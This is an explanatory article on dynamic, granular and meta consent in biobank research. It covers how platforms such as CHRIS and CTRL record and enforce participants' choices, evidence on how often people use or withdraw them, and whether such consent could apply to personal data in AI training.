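# Dynamic and granular consent from health research as a way to control personal data in AI training

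## What are dynamic and granular consent?

Dynamic consent gives research participants an ongoing way, usually through a website, to follow what happens to their data and change their choices at any time. Granular consent splits one permission into several, so that a person can agree to some types of research, data or user and refuse others. The two are often combined, but a paper form with ten boxes to tick offers only granular consent, and a website with a single on/off switch offers only dynamic consent. Both ideas come from health research, mainly from biobanks, which are organised collections of blood, tissue and other samples, kept with health data for future studies.

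### Why biobanks stopped asking about each study

The older norm in medical research was study-specific consent. Before each study, researchers told volunteers about its aims and risks and asked whether they would take part. The norm goes back to the Nuremberg Code, which followed the trials of Nazi doctors, and to the Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's principles for medical research. Both dealt with experiments on people's bodies, where the main danger was physical harm.

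Biobanks store samples for years or decades and recruit people before anyone has planned most of the research. Mikkelsen, Gjerris and colleagues (2019) point out in *Broad consent for biobanks is best* that these samples may serve dozens or hundreds of new projects a year. Asking every participant about every project would use up money meant for research, and missing replies could bias the results. Others might tire of the requests or start to answer them out of habit. UK Biobank holds data on half a million volunteers, and Barn (2025), in *Consent and its discontents*, thinks the cost of contacting them all again plausibly explains why it did not choose study-by-study consent.

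Most biobanks turned to broad consent, in which a person agrees once to future research within stated limits and a committee approves each project. It is still the internationally endorsed default, according to *From Donor to Discovery and Diagnosis* (Neamțu, Barna and colleagues, 2026). The US Common Rule, the federal regulation on research with people, allows this consent to last indefinitely, as *Reconsidering Open‐Ended Consent for Biospecimen and Health Record Research* notes.

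In exchange, participants gave up the decision about each project, and usually advance knowledge of it. In *The evolution of withdrawal*, Melham, Briceno Moraia and colleagues (2014) describe what participants agree to as "a regime of governance", meaning a set of rules and the people who apply them, so much depends on how those people interpret the rules. UK Biobank's stated purpose is research to improve the prevention, diagnosis and treatment of illness and to promote health. Barn found that its approved users included insurance firms training risk-prediction algorithms and companies selling genetic tests to consumers. Barn argues that participants could hardly have expected this, because the information leaflets explained health research through examples of disease and treatment. UK Biobank could answer that the uses were lawful and served health research. But participants who disliked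 these uses could not refuse them and stay in for everything else, although some people had asked for that option in the consultations before the project began.

### One blood sample under different kinds of consent

A hypothetical participant, Ruth, gives blood to a biobank at fifty. Twelve years later, a drug company applies to use her sample and several thousand others in an arthritis study.

Under study-specific consent, the biobank has to write to Ruth for permission. If she has moved house and the letter doesn't reach her, her sample goes unused. Under broad consent, the application goes to a data access committee, the group that decides which projects may use the collection, and Ruth will probably hear nothing about it. Some researchers have also proposed blanket consent, which sets no limits on future uses.

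Granular consent, which biobank researchers usually call tiered consent, would have given Ruth some choices at the start. According to Mikkelsen and colleagues, these usually cover particular diseases, public or private research, identified or anonymous use, and particular institutions or researchers. If she had ticked "public research only", the company would not have received her sample, but publicly funded researchers could still have used it. However, a paper form would have recorded only her choice at fifty, and she might have changed her mind by sixty-two.

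Dynamic consent lets Ruth revise her choices. She can log in, read about the arthritis study and change her setting for commercial research. *Dynamic consent* (Kaye, Whitley and colleagues, 2014) describes a version in which a biobank can offer choices as opt-ins or opt-outs. If Ruth never logs in, she is treated as having refused under an opt-in and as having agreed under an opt-out.

Meta consent means choosing in advance how one wants to be asked. Ploug and Holm (2017), in *Eliciting meta consent for future secondary research use of health data*, set it out as a grid. For each type of data or research, a person picks one of four answers:

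- ask me about every project (specific consent);
- ask me about broad categories of research (broad consent);
- always allow it (blanket consent);
- never allow it (blanket refusal).

Ruth might always allow public research but choose to be asked about each commercial project. She would then get a message asking whether she agreed to the company's application. Her preferences would not be unusual. Ploug and Holm tested the grid in a smartphone app with Danish adults. Of the 221 people who completed it, 62% wanted to be asked every time about private commercial research, compared with 30% for public research. Only 4% refused commercial research outright. Ploug and Holm had invited 1,000 people, so the figures describe those willing to try such an app, who were also somewhat better educated than the average Dane.

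Tiered and meta consent both depend on categories that research often doesn't fit. A university hospital might run the arthritis study with the company's money, and the biobank would then not know whether Ruth's tick against "private" applied. For this reason, Mikkelsen and colleagues doubt that fine-grained choices are practical in many cases. They add that such choices are demanding for participants, who must understand the options well enough to form a set of preferences they can live with.

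The term "dynamic consent" causes some confusion. Bruns and Winkler (2024), in *Dynamic consent*, distinguish the digital interface from the consent model, and use the term as a model only for asking donors about each new study. People who have worked on platforms mostly use it for the interface. Budin-Ljøsne, Teare and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Consent*, say that it is not the same as specific consent and that a participant can give broad consent through it. The difference matters because critics' warnings of endless requests apply to study-by-study consent, and much less to a website where someone can tick "always allow".

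### Where dynamic consent came from

Dynamic consent began in Italy before it had that name. A 2003 privacy code required specific consent for research, and renewed consent for new studies. Researchers in the northern province of South Tyrol wanted to set up a long-running genetic study, but the broad consent that other European biobanks used did not suit Italian law. Drawing on ideas from the early 2000s, they developed a model they called "interactive", in which continuing communication with participants would support the original consent. *Ten years of dynamic consent in the CHRIS study* (Mascalzoni, Melotti and colleagues, 2022) describes the result, the Cooperative Health Research in South Tyrol study, or CHRIS. The study has used dynamic consent since it started in 2011, and it had enrolled 13,393 adults by 2018.

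The term "dynamic consent" came from Ensuring Consent and Revocation (EnCoRe), a British project that ran from June 2008 to April 2012. According to *Reflections on dynamic consent in biomedical research* (Teare, Prictor and Kaye, 2020), its researchers coined the term in 2008 and wanted people to be able to turn consent on and off "as easily as turning on a tap". Biobanking was only one of the project's three case studies. EnCoRe's aims, as stated in the University of Oxford's *Ensuring Consent and Revocation*, cover personal information that people disclose to any kind of organisation. Under these aims, individuals should control what their information is used for, which other organisations receive it, and where and for how long it is stored. They should also be able to revoke consent and be sure that the revocation takes effect.

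Kaye was also the lead author of the paper that set out the case for dynamic consent in biobanks, which appeared online in 2014 and in print in 2015. Kaye and colleagues argued that it would benefit both researchers and participants. Software would identify participants willing to join a new study, which would make recruitment cheaper, and researchers could contact people again when the science or the law changed. Participants would learn how their samples had been used and might come to understand research better. Their preferences would stay attached to data shared with outside researchers, and the system would keep an auditable record of use. People who objected to one kind of research could decline it, and so might be less likely to withdraw from the biobank altogether.

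These were expectations. The paper predicted that savings would offset the expense in the long term, but it gave no figures for the cost of a working system. Six years later, Teare and colleagues, including Kaye, still found limited evidence of how dynamic consent affects the people who use it, and called for studies to measure its benefits and drawbacks. Adoption has also been slow, and Neamțu and colleagues report that dynamic consent remains largely at pilot scale.

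### Limiting a use and withdrawing from it

Dynamic and granular consent let people limit in advance how their data may be used and withdraw consent they gave earlier. To enforce a limit, the data custodian (the organisation that holds the data and controls who receives it) has to check each person's choices before it releases their data. To carry out a withdrawal, it has to find the data it has already stored or shared and stop further use.

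The right to withdraw from research was narrow at first. The Nuremberg Code let a subject end an experiment when continuing seemed physically or mentally impossible. The Declaration of Helsinki widened this to withdrawal at any time and without reprisal, and a 2003 UNESCO declaration added that the person's wishes should govern what happens to their samples and data afterwards. Melham and colleagues suggest that the right may have been at its strongest then. Guidelines for epidemiological research from 2009 let researchers refuse to remove stored material if they had said so at the outset.

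If Ruth withdraws from a biobank, she forbids future uses of her samples and data, because there is no experiment on her body to stop. UK Biobank offers three options. Under "no further contact", it stops writing to participants but continues to draw on their health records. Under "no further access", it also stops collecting new information, but researchers can keep using what they already have. Under "no further use", it destroys the samples and data it holds. Even then, nobody can remove a participant's data from finished studies, and Barn notes that the data also stays in datasets researchers have already obtained. Our Future Health's *How can I leave the programme?*, a page for participants in another large British health study, gives a similar warning about full withdrawal.

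UK Biobank asks people for consent to take part, but under data protection law it does not rely on consent to process their data. It relies mainly on the public interest in health research and on legitimate interest, a legal basis that allows processing without consent where the person's interests do not outweigh the organisation's. Someone who refuses a use of their data on either basis is objecting to it, which is legally distinct from withdrawing consent.

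### How an AI model learns from people's data

Suppose Ruth has also described her arthritis on a public internet forum. Her post may end up in a training corpus, the collection of text, images or other data from which an AI model learns. Developers gather this data from many sources. In the system card (a public technical report) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, Anthropic lists publicly available information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data, meaning data generated by software. Much of the web material comes from crawlers, programs that visit pages and copy them. In its summary of the training data for another model, Claude Opus 5, Anthropic (2026) gives a collection period of March 2024 to July 2026 and says its crawlers may encounter most forms of publicly available online data.

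Pretraining is usually the longest part of a language model's training. The model receives a passage from the corpus and predicts the next word, or fragment of a word. The training software compares the prediction with the actual next word, then slightly adjusts the model's weights to make the right word more likely. Weights are the numbers that determine what a model does, and a large model has billions of them. The software repeats this step across the whole corpus, each time starting from the weights that the earlier steps produced. Ruth's post slightly shifted many weights that millions of other documents also shifted, so the model has no separate entry for it that an engineer could look up and delete. Sometimes, however, a model stores a passage closely enough to reproduce it, which researchers call memorisation.

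Developers next fine-tune the model by training it further on smaller sets of chosen examples, such as good answers to questions. They often adjust it again using ratings of its responses. Both steps change the same weights. Developers increasingly look for improvements at this stage, known as post-training, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news article on an international scientific assessment.

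Then the developer releases the model. It may keep the weights on its own computers and let people use the model over the internet, or publish the weights for anyone to download, after which it cannot recall the copies. Several products can use the same weights. For example, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 share weights but have different safeguards.

People keep producing data as they use a chatbot. Some companies train later models on these conversations, so a user's question about her medication may end up in future training data. A chat log is linked to an account, as a blood sample is linked to a numbered participant, but a forum post that a crawler copied may have no name attached.

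Many of today's AI systems are general-purpose models, which developers train on mixed data without fixing all the uses in advance. Biobanks also collect material before anyone knows what it will be used for, and they have spent some twenty years working out how participants might keep a say in its use. Could the consent designs from that work let people limit the use of their personal data in AI training, or withdraw it after a model has been trained on it?

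## How does a consent platform carry a choice through to the data?

If Ruth changes her setting for commercial research, the change has to reach whoever prepares the next data file for a drug company. Two working platforms show the steps in between. CHRIS, the South Tyrolean study, lets participants change some answers on its consent form online or by phone. Australian Genomics, a research programme that offers genomic testing to patients with rare diseases and cancers, built a newer web application called CTRL ("control"). *‘CTRL’* (Haas, Teare and colleagues, 2021) describes its design.

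### Logging in and choosing

Both studies identify participants before they first log in. CHRIS participants fill in the form on a screen at the study centre during their first visit, with an assistant available, and can return to it later through a password-protected page called MyCHRIS. CTRL users need a study ID number to register. Australian Genomics creates the number only after a patient agrees, usually at an appointment, to join the study, and then emails an invitation.

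CHRIS participants must answer every question, but some answers are conditions of joining. If someone answers "no" to one of these, the assistant explains why the study needs a "yes", and a person who still refuses cannot take part. The compulsory questions therefore double as a check that people have understood what they are joining. Mascalzoni and colleagues list the questions and the kind of answer each one allows:

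| Kind of answer | Questions |
|---|---|
| "Yes" needed to take part | Having the visit and its tests; awareness that researchers will draw up family trees; awareness that there is no economic benefit; awareness of the research purpose |
| "Yes" needed to take part, reversible only by withdrawing | Processing of data and samples; storage of data; storage of samples in the biobank |
| One option needed to take part | Medical reports: collect them at the centre or receive them at home |
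| Free, and changeable at any time | Sharing data with defined partners; sharing data through portals; being contacted again; what happens to data and samples after death or incapacity; which individual research results to receive |

Some of the free questions offer more than yes or no. In case of death or incapacity, participants choose whether CHRIS should destroy, anonymise or keep using their data and samples. Sharing with partners and sharing through portals are two separate questions because partners sign a binding data transfer agreement, whereas portals are databases through which other institutions open the data to the wider research community.

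None of the optional choices in CHRIS covers the subject of the research. Participants give broad consent to research on the heart, the nervous system, metabolism and cancer, so they can't accept diabetes studies and refuse cancer studies. But they can refuse outside sharing and stay in the study, and CHRIS's own researchers will go on using their data.

CTRL gives people more say over the research itself. *Evaluation of CTRL* (Haas, Madelli and colleagues, 2023) lists 17 optional items in two sections. One section covers results, including incidental findings, which are results of possible medical value outside what the test was meant to find. The other covers future use of samples and data. In this section, participants make separate choices about universities, not-for-profit organisations, government and companies. They also choose among four types of research: general research and clinical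 care, health and biomedical research, research on populations and ancestry, and research on their own condition. They can ask for a message each time Australian Genomics shares their data.

CTRL's designers had planned to let participants choose which types of research to permit for each type of organisation. With four types of each, that would take sixteen answers instead of eight. They dropped the idea because they thought it might intimidate people or take too long. Under the simpler version, Ruth can accept or refuse companies, but she can't accept them for arthritis research alone while letting universities study anything.

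In both optional sections, participants can answer "yes", "no" or "not sure". "Not sure" is the default and counts as a "no", so these questions work as opt-ins. However, CTRL is an optional extra for patients who have already given broad consent on another form. A patient who never registers stays under that broad consent, so they permit more than a patient who registers and leaves every answer on "not sure".

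### Linking the choice to the data

CTRL stores people's choices in its own database. The study's records are in a separate one, which runs on research software called REDCap. Australian Genomics connected the two in three ways:

- CTRL emails staff a daily report of new registrations and changed choices.
- Staff can extract choices with an analysis tool and load them into REDCap.
- CTRL sends the most time-sensitive answers straight to matching fields in the participant's REDCap profile.

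Staff can then see a person's current permissions next to the study record, along with every earlier version. They still handle some changes by hand, for example by phoning the participant.

At this point, Ruth's refusal would be a "no" in one study's database, and researchers elsewhere might not know exactly what she had refused. The Data Use Ontology (DUO) is meant to solve this problem. An ontology is a shared vocabulary with fixed definitions, and DUO's vocabulary is a set of codes that software can read, describing who may use a dataset and for what. It comes from the Global Alliance for Genomics and Health, which sets standards for sharing genomic data.

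Custodians ordinarily attach these codes to a whole cohort, so everyone in it has the same permissions. Australian Genomics wrote CTRL's questions to match the codes and applied the codes to each individual's data. Two patients in the same study can therefore have different permissions, and a custodian can sort their records without rereading their consent forms.

Suppose Ruth's biobank used this design when the drug company applied for its arthritis study. The company would describe the project, and the data access committee would decide whether it should receive any data. If the committee approved, the biobank would check the codes to see whose records could go into the file. Ruth has allowed biomedical research but not companies, so her record would stay out. If a university proposed the same study and the committee approved, the university would receive her record, and Ruth would get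 an email if she had asked for one. By the time of the 2023 evaluation, Australian Genomics had emailed 50 people to say that it had shared their data.

The step from approval to the finished file is less settled than the rest. Haas and colleagues questioned whether existing databases were technically ready to include or exclude individuals according to their choices. Although the codes have fixed definitions, someone still has to decide which ones match a participant's "yes" or "no". Haas and colleagues wondered whether their own interpretation might exclude commercial or government research that participants would have accepted.

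CTRL applies a person's choice when the custodian releases data. Kaye and colleagues wanted the choice to remain in force afterwards. In their design, software encrypts a participant's preferences together with the data, using "sticky policies", machine-readable rules that stay attached when the data moves. They also proposed homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data, so that a researcher could get a result without seeing the underlying records. CHRIS instead relies on a contract that its partners sign.

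*Redefining Genomic Privacy* (Erlich, Williams and colleagues, 2014) proposes that participants, instead of the committee, approve each use of their data through a trusted mediator such as a patient group or a funding agency. To reduce the work, participants could set rules that accept studies by subject and by the researcher's reputation. They would get a regular digest of matching studies, and their data would go into each one unless they opted out in time. Researchers would agree to a common code of conduct and could do their analysis on the mediator's computers, which would log what they did. The proposal relies less on vetting researchers beforehand and more on catching misuse afterwards. Erlich and colleagues did not expect the log to reveal all misuse and saw it mainly as a deterrent.

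### What a withdrawal reaches

Withdrawing goes further than changing a setting, and how much further depends on the biobank. In a 2014 comparison of five biobanks by Melham and colleagues, UK Biobank and Sweden's LifeGene offered levels of withdrawal, while CARTaGENE, Lifelines and HUNT offered only "all or nothing".

Withdrawal levels with the same name can have different effects. Under "partial withdrawal", Our Future Health and Genomics England, which runs a national library of genomic data for research, both stop contacting the person but keep using the data they hold. Our Future Health also stops collecting new information from the person's health records. Genomics England continues to collect it, according to its *Withdrawal from the National Genomic Research Library*. Under full withdrawal, Our Future Health destroys the person's data and samples, except for data it must keep for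 auditing, archiving and troubleshooting.

These levels depend on how much contact, collection and use a person will still accept, and they don't let anyone leave one kind of research while staying in the rest. Kaye and colleagues expected that people without that option would be more likely to leave altogether, and some withdrawals from UK Biobank fit that expectation. Its oversight committee's June 2026 report says that 31 participants withdrew after press reports about insurance companies using its data, and 166 after reports about researchers in China (UK Biobank, 2026). These are tiny numbers among half a million people, and some of those who left might have done so anyway.

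When a participant chooses "no further use", UK Biobank has to remove the person's records from its own store and get researchers to stop using theirs. It used to email researchers lists of people who had withdrawn, and its contract required them to act "promptly and appropriately". In the forum thread *Handling of participant withdrawals in the future*, researcher David Hinds quotes that wording and lists the notices he had recently received, which came in May and September 2023, December 2024 and August 2025. A person who withdrew in October 2023 could therefore have stayed in a team's files for more than a year. The records would have been removed sooner if the team had refreshed its data, as a UK Biobank analyst confirmed in another thread, *Withdrawn participant IDs in dataset/bulk data* (2023).

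UK Biobank has since tightened the procedure. Most researchers now work on its Research Analysis Platform, a cloud service where they can analyse data without downloading it. The new rules, set out in *Participant withdrawals on UKB-RAP*, took effect on 1 April 2026. Researchers have a grace period to update their projects. When it ends, DNAnexus, the company that runs the platform, blocks the shared files that contained the withdrawn person's data and removes the project's database. Researchers get both back by completing the update, which takes a day or two.

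The update does not automatically clean files that researchers have made, such as a table extracted for one analysis. An analyst at UK Biobank told the forum that the deadline also covers these files, so researchers have to filter or rebuild them. One researcher in the thread worried that this would take time away from science or lead to high computing costs.

Blocking access on the platform doesn't affect copies held elsewhere. From 2012 to 2024, UK Biobank routinely let approved researchers download data without names or other direct identifiers, on condition that they deleted it when their project ended. UK Biobank reports that it allowed about 1,500 institutions to do this. About 700 institutions had failed to confirm deletion, although their contracts had expired. UK Biobank can remind them, audit them or ban them from further access, but it cannot delete the files on their computers.

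The platform also let researchers download their results without anyone checking whether the files contained participants' records. In April 2026, UK Biobank learned that sellers were offering participants' data on Xianyu, a Chinese online marketplace. For two of the three listings it identified, someone had obtained the data through a registered researcher's account. UK Biobank believes that no one bought the data, but it closed the platform on 23 April, three weeks after the new withdrawal rules took effect.

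In the message *UKB-RAP*, UK Biobank's chief executive, Collins (2026), announced that the platform would reopen in phases from September. Researchers would not be able to download results at first, and to get access they would have to confirm that they had deleted the data from finished projects. Staff would later check a limited number of outputs by hand, and an automated system would follow by early 2027. The platform was still closed in mid-September. In November, the Chinese news article *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (Caixin, 2026) again described a phased reopening, with closer checks on researchers and institutions.

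Even when a custodian controls every copy, withdrawal normally does not undo finished analyses or published results. UK Biobank's new procedure, for example, applies to data files and databases, not papers.

There are practical reasons for this. If the arthritis study reports an average for 4,000 people, a reader can't work out Ruth's measurement from it. Taking her out would mean rerunning the analysis and correcting the paper, usually for a negligible change in the result. Haas and colleagues add that if people keep leaving a dataset, this may affect the validity of findings based on it. For example, researchers may judge whether a genetic variant causes disease by counting the patients in a database who have both, and that count would keep changing.

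### Models trained on participants' data

A trained model is harder to classify. It is a product of research, like a published average, but it may have memorised individual records. UK Biobank's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) applications and models* tries to separate the two cases. Researchers who train a model on participants' data own the result, but they must return the weights to UK Biobank, which can offer them to other researchers. They may also share the trained model with outsiders, unless someone could use it to do any of the following:

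- retrieve all or part of the participants' actual data;
- generate equivalent data about individuals, whether real or synthetic;
- work much as if they had the original records.

UK Biobank treats sharing a model of that kind as giving direct access to participants' data, which its contract forbids. It also bans researchers from feeding this data into publicly available generative models, including large language models.

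The researcher who wants to share the model has to judge whether it passes this test. That judgment may be too much to leave to one party, because UK Biobank's oversight committee saw "a reasonable prospect" that people could prompt trained models to reproduce participants' data. The committee called for a faster review of the risk. If a participant later withdraws, the new procedure would remove them from the data files, but UK Biobank's guidance has no rule for models already trained on their data and doesn't require anyone to retrain those models or recall copies.

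UK LLC, which gives researchers access to data from British long-term health studies, is stricter. Under its policy of December 2025, researchers may bring AI models into its secure environment but may not take any model out, because the weights could contain participants' data. UK LLC also requires training to stay within the approved project, since a modern model may be able to predict many medical outcomes that the project wasn't meant to study. Every copy of a model therefore stays where UK LLC could delete it, but researchers can't test their models on outside data or use them in a clinic.

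### What these systems depend on

Consent platforms in health research rest on six conditions:

1. The custodian knows who the participant is. A member of staff has usually met the person or checked their details, so a choice can be tied to someone real. This knowledge goes out of date: UK Biobank no longer has valid contact details for about 9,000 participants, and CTRL's automatic messages may go to people who have died.

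2. An index links the person to the data. Researchers receive coded records, but the custodian keeps the key that connects each code to a participant. Codes can also show where a copy came from. UK Biobank's analysts traced one of the Xianyu listings to an approved project by using identifiers visible in a screenshot.

3. The custodian controls the copies. It can enforce a choice directly on its own platform. Once data is on someone else's computer, it has to rely on contracts and on the other party's cooperation.

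4. Each use is a named project. An application states who wants the data and why, which gives the custodian something to compare with a person's choices. The statement can be quite loose. In 2016 and 2017, UK Biobank moved from supplying specific data for a question set in advance to supplying wider datasets for exploratory research.

5. Someone checks the choice before release. In most biobanks, a committee reviews the project. Where participants have made different choices, the custodian must also check each person's permissions before it prepares the file.

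6. The custodian can stop future use. It can leave a person out of the next release and block files on its platform that still contain their records. It can usually do this without undoing finished research, because published results rarely let anyone recover an individual's data.

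## Do people use the choices they are given?

Most participants answer consent questions when the questions are part of enrolment. Far fewer look for them on an optional page, and hardly anyone comes back to change an answer. The best evidence comes from three working platforms: CHRIS, CTRL and one that a much larger Australian study adapted from CTRL's software.

### What participants did

CHRIS has the longest record. Mascalzoni and colleagues report that 22 of its 13,393 participants, or about one in 600, changed a choice between 2011 and 2018, and some changed several. The most common change, made 14 times, was to whether CHRIS should contact them about relevant incidental findings. Nine changes concerned data sharing, and eight concerned data and samples after death or incapacity. Half of the changes came within 18 days of the original consent, but one came more than five years after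 it.

Participants made more use of the choices on the original form, which everyone had to complete. On data sharing, 99.7% agreed to sharing with partners and 98.6% to sharing through portals. Answers varied more on what should happen after death or incapacity. About 86% let CHRIS keep using their data and samples, 9% asked it to anonymise them and 5% asked it to destroy them. More than 1,800 people therefore used a granular choice to give a less common answer, compared with 22 who used the dynamic part of the system.

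Australian Genomics tested CTRL in a study of genetic heart conditions. Staff offered it to 226 patients around the time they joined, and 35 of them (15.5%) registered. Australian Genomics later emailed 474 people, including some who had shown interest earlier but never signed up, and 56 of them (11.8%) registered. Most users logged in only once, and nobody went back to change an answer between March 2020 and July 2022. Haas and colleagues found that none of the 50 people who got an email about data sharing logged back in afterwards.

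The third study, Mackenzie's Mission, offered couples across Australia a genetic test for their chance of having a child with a severe inherited condition. Haas, Madelli and colleagues (2026), in *Individuals’ preferences for future biological sample and genomic data sharing*, analysed the choices of 18,212 people. Participants could answer ten detailed questions about future research, mostly on who might use their samples and data and for what purpose. Only 23.5% answered any of them. Everyone else gave broad consent on a different page.

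The proportion depended heavily on how people met the questions:

| How people enrolled | People | Answered at least one question |
|---|---|---|
| Online portal, no contact with staff | 17,950 | 22.6% |
| Online portal, in a couple that had asked staff about data or samples | 44 | 43.2% |
| REDCap form with the questions in the enrolment sequence | 86 | 87.2% |
| The same kind of form, with a member of staff present | 132 | 100% |

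Portal users had to open the questions through a dashboard link that was marked optional and placed below the link to their test result. About 71% of them never opened the page, so they didn't see what they could choose. Of those who did open it, 77% answered at least one question.

The two REDCap groups were small and not randomized. Most of the 86 had run into a technical problem with the portal, and the 132 took part in a pilot. Their high response rates could partly reflect who they were or the help they received. But the questions were just as optional on the REDCap form, and a technical fault seems unlikely to select people who cared four times as much about consent.

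### Whom people trust with their data

Participants in Mackenzie's Mission were much less willing to share with companies than with universities. Of those who answered, 78.2% agreed to share with universities, 78.0% with not-for-profit organisations, 59.2% with government and 33.7% with companies. Among the heart patients who used CTRL, 82.4% agreed to share with universities and 45.1% with companies. This fits Ploug and Holm's Danish app study, in which people wanted to be asked about commercial research more often than about public research.

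Haas and colleagues suggest that people might accept more commercial and government research if they knew what it involved. The form asked about "commercial" use in general, so a participant had to give the same answer for a company developing a treatment and a company pricing insurance. A low acceptance rate may therefore reflect both firm objections and caution about a vague category.

Only 31% of those who answered said yes to all seven questions about organisations and types of research. Most of the rest were willing to help some researchers but not others, and broad consent gives them no way to express that.

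Couples in which at least one partner had asked staff about data were especially cautious, with 26% of their answers being yes, compared with 66% overall. Only 19 people in this group made any choices, so the exact figures mean little. However, they all stayed in the study, and Haas and colleagues point out that worries about data had not stopped them from taking part.

### How the default decides

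Of the 18,212 people in Mackenzie's Mission, 4,288 answered detailed questions and 13,924 did not. Among those who answered, 1,444 said yes to commercial use. If a company asked for the data, the rule for interpreting silence would matter more than any answer participants gave, because three-quarters of them did not answer.

If silence counts as broad consent, and that consent includes commercial use, the company can have data from the 13,924 silent participants as well as the 1,444 who agreed. That makes 15,368 people, or 84% of the cohort. If only an express yes counts, it can have data from 1,444 people, or 8%. Applying the same two rules to a university gives 95% and 18%:

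| Who asks for the data | Silence counts as yes | Only an express yes counts |
|---|---|---|
| A company | 84% | 8% |
| A university | 95% | 18% |

The 84% holds only if the broad consent covers companies. It also depends on treating 1,216 people as silent, although they opened the page with the detailed questions and left without choosing. The portal automatically saved their answers as "unsure", and Haas and colleagues left these answers out of the analysis because the people had given broad consent elsewhere. Under CTRL's rule that "not sure" means no, the company's share would fall from 84% to 78%.

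Neither rule is likely to match what participants want. If the people who didn't answer felt the same way as those who did, about a third of the cohort would accept commercial use. The true figure would be higher if people who seek out an optional page are more worried than the rest, which might well be the case. The pilot group allows a small check, because everyone in it answered. Across all ten questions, 69% of their answers were yes, close to the 66% for all groups combined. So there is no strong sign that the people who answered were unusually restrictive, but this evidence is limited because the pilot group had only 132 people, who answered with staff beside them.

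Asking everyone during enrolment would make the default much less important, because it applies only to people who don't answer. If 87% had answered, as in the small REDCap group, and a third of them had accepted use by companies, then companies could use data from about 42% of people if silence counted as consent, and 29% if it counted as refusal.

Germany's electronic patient record shows the same effect across a whole country. From 2021, people with statutory health insurance had to request a record, and only about 1% had one by 2023. In 2025 insurers began to create a record for every member who did not object, and they reported that year that around 5% had objected. The record is mainly for treatment, and people can keep it while refusing research use, so the 5% doesn't measure objection to research. But the comparison suggests that most people accepted whichever arrangement they were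 given.

### What low use might mean

The simplest explanation is that people are content. The CTRL users who asked for messages about data sharing had shown some interest, and the messages gave them an occasion to object, but they did nothing. If the platform was working, they had little reason to object, because Australian Genomics had agreed to share data only as each person's choices allowed. But they may also not have read the email.

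Contentment with broad consent is a weaker explanation for people who never saw the questions. In the Mackenzie's Mission pilot, where everyone answered, about 28% of the answers were no. If the pilot participants had used the portal, most would probably have skipped the page, and the study would have recorded broad consent for them. Haas and colleagues accept that broad consent "was not necessarily an active preference" for the people who gave it.

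Inattention probably explains much of why people don't use the choices they are given. Couples waiting for a genetic test result, or patients with a heart condition, have more pressing things to think about than data sharing. Even CTRL's users, who had chosen to register, spent about two minutes on a page containing a three-minute video, so most can't have watched it all.

The timing of changes in Mackenzie's Mission also suggests that people revise their choices when something draws their attention to them. About 7% of the portal users who had made choices later changed them, far more than in CHRIS, but 61% of the changes came within an hour of the first answer. Two later events gave people a reason to log in again. In the week after receiving their test results, 42 people made 202 changes. Another 43 made 219 changes after the study warned that the portal would close and their answers would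 become final.

More than half of these changes were from "unsure" to "yes", which is closer to completing an answer than to changing one's mind. But for commercial use, people who had been unsure most often settled on "no".

Poor design can cause low use just as inattention can, but a study can improve its design. The dashboard in Mackenzie's Mission is the clearest case. *Insights From the Development of a Dynamic Consent Platform* (Xiong, Bonner and colleagues, 2024) describes a more active approach, taken by a Queensland programme called ATHENA. Staff phoned 99 people picked at random from a group who had agreed to further contact about COVID-19 research. They reached 67, of whom 59 agreed to receive a link to the consent platform and 44 logged on. That is 44% of everyone selected, compared with 12% for CTRL's emails. The phone call was not the only difference, because ATHENA's participants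 had already said they were open to more research and the platform offered them a particular study to join.

Some people may also value a safeguard that they don't expect to use. In a 2014 survey of some CHRIS participants, respondents valued being able to change their choices, although almost none had ever done so. Mascalzoni and colleagues expect more changes to these choices as CHRIS grows and shares more data. In Mackenzie's Mission, 57.5% of those who answered wanted a message every time the study shared their data. A person who is happy with today's research partners may still want to be able to withdraw if the partners change.

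Low use is therefore reasonable evidence that most people are satisfied if, as in CHRIS, everyone has seen the questions and can easily return to them. It is very weak evidence of what people want if most of them never opened the page. Average use can also mislead, because people may make little use of their choices for years and then use them heavily within a few weeks.

### Sudden waves of withdrawal

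England's national data opt-out lets patients stop the use of their confidential health information for research and planning. It began in 2018, and patients can set it online or in the NHS app. NHS Digital (2021), which then ran the health service's national data systems, counted 1,650,355 opt-outs on 1 May 2021, only about 72,000 more than in June 2020.

In May 2021 the government announced a plan to collect patients' records from family doctors in a central database. People who did not want their data shared had until 23 June to opt out, according to Understanding Patient Data, a British organisation that studies public views on health data. Privacy campaigners and some doctors objected to the plan. About 107,000 people opted out in May and nearly 1.3 million in June, Kelly reported in *NHS Data Sharing Plans Delayed Again as Millions of Patients Opt-out*. By 1 July there were 3,032,917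 opt-outs, covering 4.97% of patients registered with a family doctor, according to official figures in use MY data's *National Data Opt-Out updated figures* (2021).

Almost eighteen times as many people opted out in one month as in the eleven months before May. The setting had been available to them for three years, but the government had now announced a specific use of their data, set a deadline and prompted a public campaign.

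The wave of opt-outs also affected the collection as a whole. According to a Computer Weekly timeline, NHS Digital postponed it on 8 June to give people more time to understand it, and said on 20 July that it would start only after meeting three conditions. Individual opt-outs cannot formally veto a project, but many arriving together can put pressure on the people running it.

Even so, the 4.97% opt-out rate does not reflect an informed choice by the whole population, because around half of adults in England were still unaware of the plan at the end of July. Some people may also have opted out because of false information. NHS Digital linked a smaller rise in opt-outs in September and October 2020 to social media posts that made incorrect claims about the opt-out.

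Many people also seem unsure what they have chosen. *GPDOO numbers* (2026), by the medical privacy campaign group medConfidential, puts the share of people who believe they have opted out at 20%, well above the share who have. NHS England's *The opt out landscape and patient choice*, part of a public consultation on health data, describes the system as complex and potentially confusing. Someone who wrongly believes they have opted out has no reason to look for the setting, so their silence would not mean they agree.

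Not everyone who opts out opposes research. In Understanding Patient Data's *About the UK Patient Data Sentiment Tracker*, 64% of people who said they had opted out were confident that the NHS had strong protections for their data, compared with 52% on average. They were also more likely than average to support using patient data to develop digital tools. Some may have been wrong about having opted out, but the results suggest that many want control over their data without wanting to end research. A single national opt-out doesn't distinguish them from people who object to all research.

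The genetic testing company 23andMe filed for bankruptcy in March 2025, which raised the prospect that a new owner would acquire its customers' genetic data. California's attorney general reminded people how to delete theirs. In June, the company's interim chief executive, Joe Selsavage, told a US House committee that 1.9 million customers, about 15% of the total, had asked to have their data deleted since the filing.

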